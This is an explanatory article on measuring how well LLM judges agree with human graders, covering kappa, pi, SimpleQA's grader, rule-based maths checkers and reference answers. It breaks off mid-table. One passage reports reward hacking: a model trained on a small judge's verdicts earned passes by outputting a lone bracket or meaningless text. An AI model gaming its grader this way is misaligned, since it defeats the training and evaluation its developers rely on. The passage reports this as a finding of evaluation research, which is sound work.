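# How reliable language models are as judges of AI agents' actions and answers

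## What an LLM judge does and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to give a verdict or score on another system's output. An LLM is a program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It can answer questions and summarise documents, and when a developer connects it to a browser or other software, it can also carry out tasks as an agent. Developers now often use an LLM judge to decide whether an answer was right or whether an agent finished its task. Many published scores for AI systems are counts of these verdicts, so their accuracy depends on the judge's accuracy.

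### The prompt and the verdict

Most judges are general-purpose models, and the prompt alone turns them into graders. The prompt usually contains the task given to the system being judged, that system's output, instructions on what counts as correct, and the format for the verdict. It may also contain a reference answer, which is taken as correct, for the judge to compare with the output. Grading with a reference answer is called reference-based, and grading without one is called reference-free.

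*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of legal question answering on South Korean fire-safety regulations, using real questions from the public and official replies from the National Fire Agency. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers using a very short prompt. Its instructions were to return "1" if the candidate answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the official one, "0" otherwise, and nothing else. The question, the official answer and the candidate answer followed. The prompt did not define "sufficiently comprehensive" and had no rule for answers more detailed than the official reply.

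Other judges return a score, say from 0 to 100, or choose the better of two answers. Many also explain their verdicts. A single-character verdict is easier to count, but a person can check an explanation when the verdict looks odd.

### Three different jobs

A judge grading a final answer looks only at what the other system concluded. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) used trivia questions for this, such as which Australian Roger Federer beat to win his first Wimbledon singles title in 2003. The judge received the reference answer, Mark Philippoussis, and the candidate's reply, and had to respond with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". It should accept a reply that gives the right name in a friendly sentence, but not one that names another Australian player.

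A judge can also check whether a source text supports the claims in an answer, a property called groundedness. For example, a meeting transcript might record that a team settled on a price of 25 euros and put off choosing a colour, while a summary says the team agreed on 25 euros and on yellow. With both texts in its prompt, the judge should find support for the price but not for the colour. A claim that is true is still ungrounded if the source doesn't support it.

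A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run, including its observations, stated reasoning, actions and final output. Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent to cancel an order and refund the money. The trajectory shows the agent opening the order, pressing "cancel" and telling the customer that the refund is on its way, but it contains no refund request. The final message alone looks like a success. To catch the failure, the judge has to read the trajectory, which may be very long, and notice that the refund request is missing.

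### Why developers use judges

Human grading is slow and expensive. Rule-based checking programs work well when the answer is a number or a database entry, but badly when a correct answer can take many forms. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a high score doesn't mean the answer is correct. When two models were given the relevant legal documents for the fire-safety questions, a small model called Exaone3.5-2.4B scored 37.1 on one version of ROUGE and GPT-4o scored only 26.5. Yet GPT-4o, acting as the judge, passed 14% of the small model's answers and 59% of its own. Favouritism is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points.

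Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the method and published the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They collected around 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of chatbot answers to 80 two-part questions. They then had GPT-4 choose between the same answers. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

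Those votes recorded which answer people liked better. GPT-4 did much worse at judging whether an answer was correct. Zheng and colleagues gave it wrong solutions to ten maths questions, each in two orders, and it accepted the wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve basic problems of this kind when asked separately, but the faulty solution in the prompt misled it. Failures dropped to 6 of 20 when GPT-4 had to work out its own answer before grading, and to 3 of 20 when the researchers generated that answer in a separate step and inserted it as a reference.

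### Counting agreements and errors

To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with ground truth, meaning whatever the study takes as the correct result. Often that is a set of labels from human graders. A false pass occurs when the judge accepts an output that is wrong, and a false fail when it rejects an output that is right. Chae and colleagues checked their GPT-4o judge in this way on answers that GPT-4o had written, and reported all four possible combinations:

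| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | a = 61.2% | b = 0.9% (false passes) |
| Judge: incorrect | c = 10.8% (false fails) | d = 27.1% |

The agreement rate is the share of items on which the two graders give the same verdict:

A = a + d = 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%

This number is easy to understand and easy to inflate. If 95% of a system's answers are right, a judge that passes everything without looking agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

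κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here E is the agreement to expect if the two graders kept their overall pass rates but handed out their verdicts independently of each other. In the fire-safety check the judge passed J = a + b = 62.1% of answers and people passed H = a + c = 72.0%. Then:

E = J × H + (1 − J) × (1 − H) = 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553

κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74

Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, so this judge was about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of exactly 0. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on the 2023 chatbot questions corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48, although the percentage leaves out ties.

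Some researchers prefer Scott's pi, an older statistic from 1955. It has the same formula as kappa apart from the chance term, which uses the average of the two pass rates, M = (J + H) / 2:

E = M² + (1 − M)²

Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to pi between versions of their paper. They object that kappa takes each grader's pass rate as given, so its chance correction removes part of the difference between a strict grader and a lenient one, even though that difference is part of what the researcher wants to measure. With pass-or-fail verdicts, pi's chance term is larger than kappa's by exactly (J − H)² / 2. For the fire-safety judge, the gap is about 0.005, and both statistics round to 0.74. The choice matters more when the two pass rates are far apart.

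### The direction of the errors

The fire-safety judge disagreed with the human graders on 11.7% of answers. False fails made up 10.8% of all answers and false passes 0.9%, so more than nine in ten of the judge's errors were false fails. The agreement rate of 88.3% and the score of 0.74 don't reflect this imbalance. If the judge's and the humans' grades were swapped, there would be 10.8% false passes and 0.9% false fails, but the agreement rate, kappa and pi would stay the same.

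The real judge understates the share of correct answers, marking 62.1% correct where people accept 72.0%, while its mirror image would overstate it, marking 72.0% correct where people accept 62.1%. When the agreement rate is 88.3%, the judge's score can differ from the human score by 0 to 11.7 points, depending on how far false passes and false fails cancel out. Here the difference is 9.9 points, close to the maximum, and correcting for it requires knowing the rate of each kind of error.

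Precision and recall separate them:

Precision = a / (a + b) = 61.2 / 62.1 = 98.6%

Recall = a / (a + c) = 61.2 / 72.0 = 85.0%

Precision is the share of the judge's passes that went to correct answers. Recall is the share of correct answers that the judge passed. A pass from this judge is very good evidence that an answer is right, but a fail is much weaker evidence that it is wrong, because people accepted 28% of the answers it failed.

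The raw counts somewhat exaggerate the imbalance between false fails and false passes. Most of the answers were right, so the judge had more chances for a false fail than for a false pass. It rejected 15.0% of right answers and accepted 3.2% of wrong ones, a ratio of nearly five to one, compared with twelve to one in the raw counts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking a pass-or-fail judge against held-out human labels and reporting both the share of right outputs it accepts (recall) and the share of wrong outputs it rejects. For this judge, those rates are 85.0% and 96.8%.

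One of the false fails concerned a question about whether any places on vehicle ramps open to the outside air need no fire detector. The official reply cited an exemption for places where air flows in from outside and advised the questioner to consult the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer listed eight kinds of exempt place, including that one. People accepted the answer, but the judge rejected it. Chae and colleagues suspect that the judge treated the official reply as an absolute standard and marked down answers that were more specific. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that it rejected answers for being less specific than a strict grader would like. Both could be true, since the prompt did not specify how much detail an answer needed. Thakur and colleagues' human guidelines for grading trivia answers explicitly allow extra information as long as it is not wrong, and fail underspecified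 answers.

Judges are not generally strict, either. Thakur and colleagues estimated how their trivia judges behaved when they were not applying the criteria properly, and most leaned towards marking answers "correct". Evaluators therefore have to measure whether a judge leans strict or lenient for each judge and task.

### Why people are the yardstick

Whether a kappa of 0.74 is good depends on how clear-cut the task is, because two careful people nearly always reach the same verdict on some tasks and often differ on others. Researchers therefore have two or more people grade the same items separately, then compare the judge's agreement with these people to their agreement with each other.

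A judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret beside people's agreement with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. Its judge, the open model Llama 3.3 70B, reached a kappa of 0.52 with an expert in classifying what became of the disputed claim. That is close to the 0.54 between the same expert and a second one, who worked blind on 100 of the 320 responses, though it would look poor on its own. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which has a judge flag violations of a written rubric, agreement was higher and the two figures were again close. Judge and people agreed 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, while pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

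The fire-safety judge does worse on this comparison. Two of the paper's authors graded the answers independently and reached a kappa of 0.88, well above the judge's 0.74, though they had the relevant legal documents and the judge did not. On the trivia questions, human graders reached a pi of 0.96 against their own majority vote, while the best judges reached about 0.88. So the judge with a kappa of 0.52 came closer to human performance on its task than the best trivia judges did on theirs.

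When two experts agree only moderately with each other, a judge that agrees with them equally well can stand in for one of them, but its labels are still doubtful, as theirs are. If people agree closely with each other but not with the model, the model's labels are clearly at fault. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) gives an example from a related task, in which a language model marked lines of meeting transcripts for deletion as empty chatter. On European Parliament transcripts, the two human annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other but endorsed only 4% of the model's deletions.

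Measuring agreement takes slightly more care with scores on a scale than with pass-or-fail verdicts, because some disagreements are larger than others. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge and a panel of five experts gave the same score on a five-level scale 66.7% of the time, but were within one level of each other on 98.5% of examples. A weighted version of kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.84 between the judge and the panel. Between pairs of experts, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

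A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, as GPT-4 did in 2023. This can happen when the judge sides with the majority more consistently than individual people do. For example, if each person sides with the majority 90% of the time, independently of the others, two people choosing between two answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A judge that always sided with the majority would agree with each of them 90% of the time. People also may not hold their choices firmly. When Zheng and colleagues showed voters a GPT-4 judgment that contradicted their own, the voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

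### Consistent and still wrong

Self-agreement is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it is run several times on the same item. High self-agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because repeated runs reveal only random variation. If a model misreads the instructions or systematically overrates fluent writing, it will probably do so on every run, and averaging the runs would not remove the error.

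Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested this with two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times, using the same rubric. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human graders and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score all three times for 92.3% of the answers, and its correlation with the human average was somewhat higher, at 0.340. Disagreement among the human graders cannot explain these low correlations, since the average correlation between pairs of graders was 0.967. Both judges are weak by current standards, and so was the model that wrote the answers, so the size of the error is weak evidence about stronger judges.

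Stronger judges can still show the same pattern. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and three senior law students grade the same legal reasoning about freedom-of-expression cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The LLM judges were consistent with one another but only weakly aligned with the students. The case against the judges is less clear than in Tiwari's experiment, because their average scores ranked the three tested prompts in the same order as the students' did, for both comprehensiveness and conciseness. The judges could therefore have identified the prompt the students rated best, while still being a poor guide to how the students would grade a particular answer.

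## Grading a final answer against a reference answer

Judges agree with people most closely when the answer being graded is short and the prompt includes the correct answer. The judge, or a program that runs before it, first extracts the final answer from the response, which may include pages of working. The judge then compares this answer with the reference answer by meaning rather than wording, and returns a verdict.

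In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a typical prompt for the comparison, containing the question, the reference answer and the answer extracted from the response. They instructed it to explain step by step whether the two answers meant the same thing and to finish with a 1 or a 0. They also told it that it did not need to answer the question itself.

Grading can go wrong before the judge compares any answers, when the final answer is extracted from the response. Suppose a response tries 12, finds a mistake and settles on 15, the correct answer. If the extraction step picks out 12, the judge will mark the response wrong even though it compares the two numbers correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, reports that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition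 problems, by up to 10 points.

### The prompts that benchmarks use

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. To make the answers easy to grade, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues required each question to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time and that two people reached independently (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). The judge, which they identify only as a prompted ChatGPT model, gives each reply one of three labels. The example replies below answer the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

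| Label | Meaning | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the full reference answer and contradicts none of it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Does not give the full reference answer, but contradicts none of it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The prompt also contains worked examples and rules for common cases. A reply may leave out whatever the question already implies, so "San Francisco" matches "San Francisco, California". A misspelled name is acceptable if it clearly refers to the same person. A number must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so 115k and 124k both match 120k, but 113k does not.

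The "not attempted" label separates models that guess from models that admit ignorance. Wei and colleagues combine the labels into an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of attempted questions. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

An incorrect answer counts twice as much as a non-answer in the denominator of the F-score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, but Sonnet left 35.0% unattempted and GPT-4o only 1.0%, so their F-scores were fairly close, at 35.0 and 38.4. If the judge had labelled all of Sonnet's non-answers "incorrect", Sonnet's F-score would have dropped to 28.9, even though the judge would not have marked any wrong answer as correct.

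Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) later cleaned up the questions and revised the grader in *SimpleQA Verified*. To find the grader's weak points, they ran the original version ten times on each response at a very high temperature, then read the responses on which its verdicts varied most. These included correct answers with extra information, approximately correct numbers, replies that hedged, and replies that claimed the information did not exist.

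Under the revised prompt, the judge considers only the part of a reply that directly answers the question. Numeric reference answers now have an acceptable range. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. The original grader rejected 8,333, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. When Haas and colleagues added these ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4. The ranges also removed an inconsistency in the original prompt, where one example broke the significant-figure rule by accepting a height of 1.75 metres against a reference of 1.73.

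The revised prompt also classes replies that list several guesses without choosing one as not attempted. The original prompt classed them as incorrect, which lowers a model's score more. SimpleQA Verified uses gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 as the judge for its 1,000 questions.

Other researchers reuse the SimpleQA questions with different graders. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses the original grading prompt with GPT-5-mini. *Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter prompt that has the same three labels but no worked examples, and it counts incomplete answers as incorrect. Wei and colleagues define an incomplete answer as "not attempted" if it doesn't contradict the reference answer, although one of their worked examples marks "Malia" incorrect when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's two children. Two papers that report SimpleQA scores can therefore define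 "incorrect" and "not attempted" differently.

Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp also rely on language models to compare answers with a reference (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 expert-level questions, some multiple-choice and some short-answer, each with a known solution that is unambiguous and easy to verify. BrowseComp, a test for agents that search the web, has 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to check, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025).

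Different papers can also use different judges. *BrowseMaster* (2025) used xVerify-9B, a model trained to check answers, for BrowseComp, and GPT-4o for GAIA, another test of agents that use the web. A reader comparing two BrowseComp scores needs to know which judge was used for each.

### What the reference answer adds

Chandak and colleagues measured how much a judge gains from seeing the reference answer. They wanted an alternative to multiple-choice tests, which models can partly solve without knowing the subject. They trained a small model to pick answers from the options without seeing the questions, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. In their alternative, answer matching, the model answers freely and a judge compares its response with the reference.

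In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered MATH problems from the hardest level. The researchers graded its work in several ways and compared each set of verdicts with those of Math-Verify, a rule-based checker they treated as ground truth.

| Grading method | Scott's pi against the rule-based checker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as judge, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
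| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with a separate true-or-false question for each option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

DeepSeek v3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the small Qwen3 model, but it graded much worse without the reference answer than Qwen3 did with it. Chandak and colleagues cite a similar result from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025), which found that in business and finance, small models with a reference answer graded better than larger models without one.

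A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. Without one, it has to decide whether the response is correct, which for a hard problem usually means solving it or checking every step. For example, adding up all whole numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5 takes several steps, and it is easy to count the multiples of 15 twice and get 2,733. A judge that has the reference answer, 2,418, only has to notice that the two numbers differ.

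A reference answer also makes the judge less likely to accept a convincing but wrong answer. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 accepted far fewer faulty maths solutions when its prompt included a reference. Chandak and colleagues found that newer models also tend to accept wrong answers when they judge without one. More than 80% of the errors made by DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini in this setting were false passes.

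Comparing an answer with a reference is not always easier than checking it directly. If the task is to produce a network that contains a loop, a program can simply look for the loop. Comparing the response with a reference network means working out whether the two are the same apart from their labels, which can be much harder, and a different network with a loop would be just as correct. Translation, summarisation and programming tasks also have many acceptable outputs, so comparing an output with a single reference is not enough to determine whether it is good.

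MATH answers are mostly numbers or formulas. To test the grading of answers in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues removed the options from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge. Two people graded the responses against the reference answers, often using a web search or a calculator, and spent more than a minute per response on average. Recent models that saw the reference agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges that did not see the reference did clearly worse.

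If the reference is wrong, a judge that follows its instructions will pass responses that repeat the mistake and fail responses that avoid it. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA questions have a faulty reference or some other defect. One question had two correct answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Gupta and Joshi cite a much higher rate for tasks in which a model writes database queries, where 62% of a sample had annotation errors.

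Comparing a judge's grades with people's will not reveal errors in the reference answers if the people grade against the same references. Chandak and colleagues' annotators had to use the references because the questions covered too many specialist fields for them to judge the answers unaided. The results therefore show that a judge can apply reference answers as people would, but not that the references are correct. Haas and colleagues checked SimpleQA's references separately by comparing them with web sources and removing questions on which the sources conflicted.

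### Agreement with people, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, few models could grade answers against a reference well. Thakur and colleagues tested eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs as judges of answers to 400 trivia questions. They chose trivia because people rarely disagree about the answers, so they could attribute most disagreement to the judge. Only GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 reached a pi in the high 0.80s. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored only 0.59, although its raw agreement with people was well above 80%. Many judges even misgraded answers that matched the reference word for word.

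Even the three best judges gave scores that differed from the human scores by up to 5 points. But for ranking models, a much cruder program was enough, one that passed any response containing a reference answer as a string of text. Its pi was only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine answering models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, because its errors affected all the models similarly.

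A year later, the 1.7-billion-parameter model in Chandak and colleagues' experiment did better than any of these judges. The comparison is rough because the questions and the ground truth were different. But Chandak and colleagues also found that older models were poor at matching answers, and they conclude that the method became dependable only with recent models.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) contains the most detailed recent check of a judge on short answers. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, graded answers by GPT-4o and by itself to questions from five datasets, two of them mathematical. Two people then graded 400 of these answers against the references without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had passed half of the 400 and failed the other half.

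| Graders compared | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Disagreements in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 97.5% | 0.95 | 10 |
| Judge and person 1 | 98.8% | 0.97 | 5 |
| Judge and person 2 | 96.2% | 0.93 | 15 |

The counts show, as the kappas do not, that the judge sided with person 1 on all ten answers that divided the two people, and that both people opposed the judge on five others. With only two possible verdicts, no other split fits all three disagreement counts. If the two people were right whenever they agreed, the judge was clearly wrong on 5 of 400 answers. It showed no sign of favouring its own answers, since its agreement with people was nearly the same for both answering models.

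Six of the ten answers on which the two people disagreed came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that its reference answers are ambiguous. On SimpleQA, the two people agreed on all 80 answers, and the judge disagreed with them on two.

The even split between passes and fails raises kappa. Suppose that 4% of a judge's passes and 4% of its fails are wrong, so it agrees with people 96% of the time. Kappa is 0.92 if half of its verdicts are passes, but 0.75 if 93% are, as was the case for GPT-4o's answers on HotpotQA. The figures of 0.97 and 0.93 would therefore probably be lower on a typical batch of answers from a strong model.

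The same kind of imbalance explains two very different results for the SimpleQA judge. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its verdicts on model answers, 100 for each label, and disagreed with two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge failed 56 of that person's answers, 15 of them mistakenly. If it passed no wrong answers, it rejected 15 of 959 acceptable answers, or 1.6%. That rate is low, but the person made so few real errors that more than a quarter of the fails were wrong. GPT-4o answered only about 38% of the questions correctly, so at the same error rate just 1% of the judge's fails would be wrong. As models improve, a larger share of the answers that a judge fails will be correct.

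### Rule-based checkers

Developers who train models on mathematics problems often use rule-based checkers, which use little compute and always give the same verdict on the same answer. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. The VERL checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. One of those two is Hugging Face's Math-Verify, which Chandak and colleagues also used in their experiment. The labels came from GPT-4o, which agreed with human annotators on 1,000 examples with a kappa of 0.93.

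When these programs passed a mathematics answer, it was almost certainly right, with a precision of at least 0.99. Their recall was lower:

| Checker | Recall on four mathematics datasets | Recall on general science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.47 |

Gupta and Joshi summarise these results as an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 in general science, meaning that the programs rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers and 42% to 65% of correct science answers. The programs usually rejected a correct answer because it was in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the reference has π/4. GPT-4o's labels also contain some errors, but far too few to explain the science figures.

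Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare by rule. It depends on the checker's settings too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference.

Language models more often err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, one study in the synthesis found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Language models given a reference answer therefore do not always reach the near-perfect agreement that Chandak and colleagues found. Another model in the synthesis, AceMath-7B-RM, leaned towards rejecting answers. It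 accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

False passes are especially harmful when the judge's verdicts are the training signal. Huang and colleagues trained a model using a small judge they had fine-tuned to check answers. The model eventually got passes by producing a single opening bracket or a long run of meaningless text.

Combining the two methods avoids many of the errors. The rule-based checker grades the answers first, and a language model re-examines only those the checker rejected. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the mathematics datasets for the checkers, adding a small specialised judge to the Hugging Face checker raised recall from 0.88 to 0.98 and lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.98.

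### How much the short answers explain

Much of the high agreement comes from answers that almost any method would grade correctly. When Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, judge all the mathematics answers, its precision was 0.97 to 0.99 and its recall 0.88 to 0.94. They then removed every answer that the Hugging Face checker had already passed, which left the wrong answers and the correct ones in unfamiliar forms. On these answers, the model's average precision was 0.79 and its average recall 0.59. A model trained specifically to check answers did better, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86.

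The choice of questions also helps. SimpleQA excludes questions on which two people gave different answers. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without the multiple-choice options, which removed more than half of their initial set. They acknowledge that their figures describe judges on the questions best suited to this method.

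GPT-4o agreed with people more closely when grading short answers than long ones. Its kappa against people was 0.93 on Huang and colleagues' mathematics and science answers, but 0.74 on the fire-safety questions, which had longer reference answers and a loosely defined grading standard. The two tests also differed in language, prompts and the mix of right and wrong answers, so length and ambiguity probably account for only part of the gap.

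A judge's accuracy may depend less on the length of the answer than on whether the judge has one clear fact to check. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested a judge on 500 single facts, some from short answers and some from long ones. The judge was right 92% of the time on the short answers and 94% on the long ones. The researchers had used separate examples to develop the prompt's detailed conditions for matters such as omissions and acceptable vagueness.

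Legal writing is harder to divide in this way because much of its quality depends on the interpretation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and a language model's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's.

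## Equivalent answers in another form and partly correct answers

A reference answer is usually one of several correct ways to answer a question. The judge has to accept the others and still reject replies that merely look similar. The table gives an example of each common kind of difference between a correct reply and the reference answer, and a case where the same kind of difference makes a reply wrong.

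| Difference | Reference answer | Correct reply | When such a reply would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | √6P/18 | P/(3√6) | The question requires a particular form |
| Units | 1,500 m | 1.5 km | The reply is just "1.5" and the question specifies metres |
| Rounding | 1/3 | 0.33 | The question requires an exact value |
| Alias | Mark Twain | Samuel Clemens | The question asks for the author's pen name |
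| More detail | Algeria | Oran, Algeria | The added detail is false |
| Less detail | 14 July 1789 | 1789 | The question asks for the day, not just the year |
| Another valid answer | 23 | 29, for a prime number between 20 and 30 | The question asks for the smallest one |

The two formulas in the first row come from PHYBench, a set of physics problems. In this problem, a ball rests on three others, which are held together by a rope around them. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives the reference answer, but PHYBench's grading program scores a formula by how many edits separate it from the reference, and it gave the model no credit. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report this case in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit of six physics benchmarks.

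A calculation can settle most differences in notation and units. Other differences are harder to judge because the same two answers can be equivalent for one question but not for another.

### Unstated assumptions

Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, argue that whether two answers are equivalent often depends on unstated assumptions. One of their examples is the pair 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. If the reference answer is 1 + π, then 1 + 3.14 is wrong in an exact calculation but acceptable in an applied problem where a rounded value of π is good enough. The judge has to guess how much rounding the question's author would accept.

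The guess matters because a small change in tolerance can reverse a verdict, as it did for SimpleQA's question about UN Volunteers. Writing the tolerance into the reference removes the guess, but somebody has to do this for every question.

Zhao and colleagues instead tried to learn the missing assumptions from a judge's mistakes. They ran the judge on 5,000 labelled answers and collected the cases where it disagreed with the label. They grouped the recurring mistakes and wrote a rule for each group, with examples of where it applies and similar-looking examples of where it doesn't. They turned rules that a program can apply, such as a numerical tolerance or a unit conversion, into code, and put rules that need judgement into the prompt. They accepted a piece of code only if rerunning all 5,000 examples showed no new errors. The code grades new answers first, and GPT-5.4-Mini grades any that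 the code can't decide.

| Grading method | Average accuracy on four sets of labelled answers |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 57.4% |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based checker | 65.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained to check answers | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the standard prompts | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the improved prompt | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the improved prompt and the code | 93.1% |

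Rewriting the prompt gained only about a quarter of a point, while the code added a modest 1.8 points, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. A person can also read and change the tolerance in the code, whereas a model's tolerance is hard to see and may vary from question to question.

The method learns the annotators' conventions from their labels. If the annotators accepted answers within 1% of the reference, the code will accept them too, even on a benchmark meant to require exact values. The 93.1% accuracy therefore measures agreement with those annotators' conventions, and a developer with different conventions would need the method to relearn some of the rules.

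### Incomplete references

Even a judge with perfect tolerances will mark a correct answer wrong if the reference list omits it. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied this problem using EVOUNA, a collection of five AI systems' answers to trivia questions and questions that people had typed into a search engine. EVOUNA labels each answer by comparing it with a list of references. Feng and colleagues instead had people look up the facts without seeing the references, and estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct are wrong.

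Some of these references were out of date. A list of accepted answers that names David Cameron as Britain's prime minister was complete in 2015, but a judge that relies on it today will mark every correct answer wrong. Other references left out a valid alternative or were partly wrong.

When LLM judges see only the reference answers, gaps in those references can lead them to underrate correct answers. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that their annotators considered correct but EVOUNA had marked as incorrect. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, where 1 means correct. Judges that also received facts from Wikipedia gave them average scores between 0.65 and 0.78. On a larger set of 624 answers, a pass-or-fail judge with only the references wrongly failed 66 answers and wrongly passed 5. Most of the wrongly failed answers involved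 incomplete references.

This imbalance suggests that a grader should trust a match with the reference and doubt a mismatch, and Feng and colleagues designed their grader, FactForm, to do this. It passes an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer also contains a false statement about what was asked. Otherwise, it consults a short note of facts from Wikipedia. A model writes the search queries from the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer can't bias the search in its favour. If the note doesn't settle whether an answer that differs from the references is correct, the judge relies on its own knowledge.

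They then compared FactForm with other graders on new answers, 384 of which people had labeled correct or incorrect. The lenient error is the average score a grader gave to wrong answers, and the strict error is 1 minus its average score for correct answers.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Passing any answer that contains a reference | 0.058 | 0.284 |
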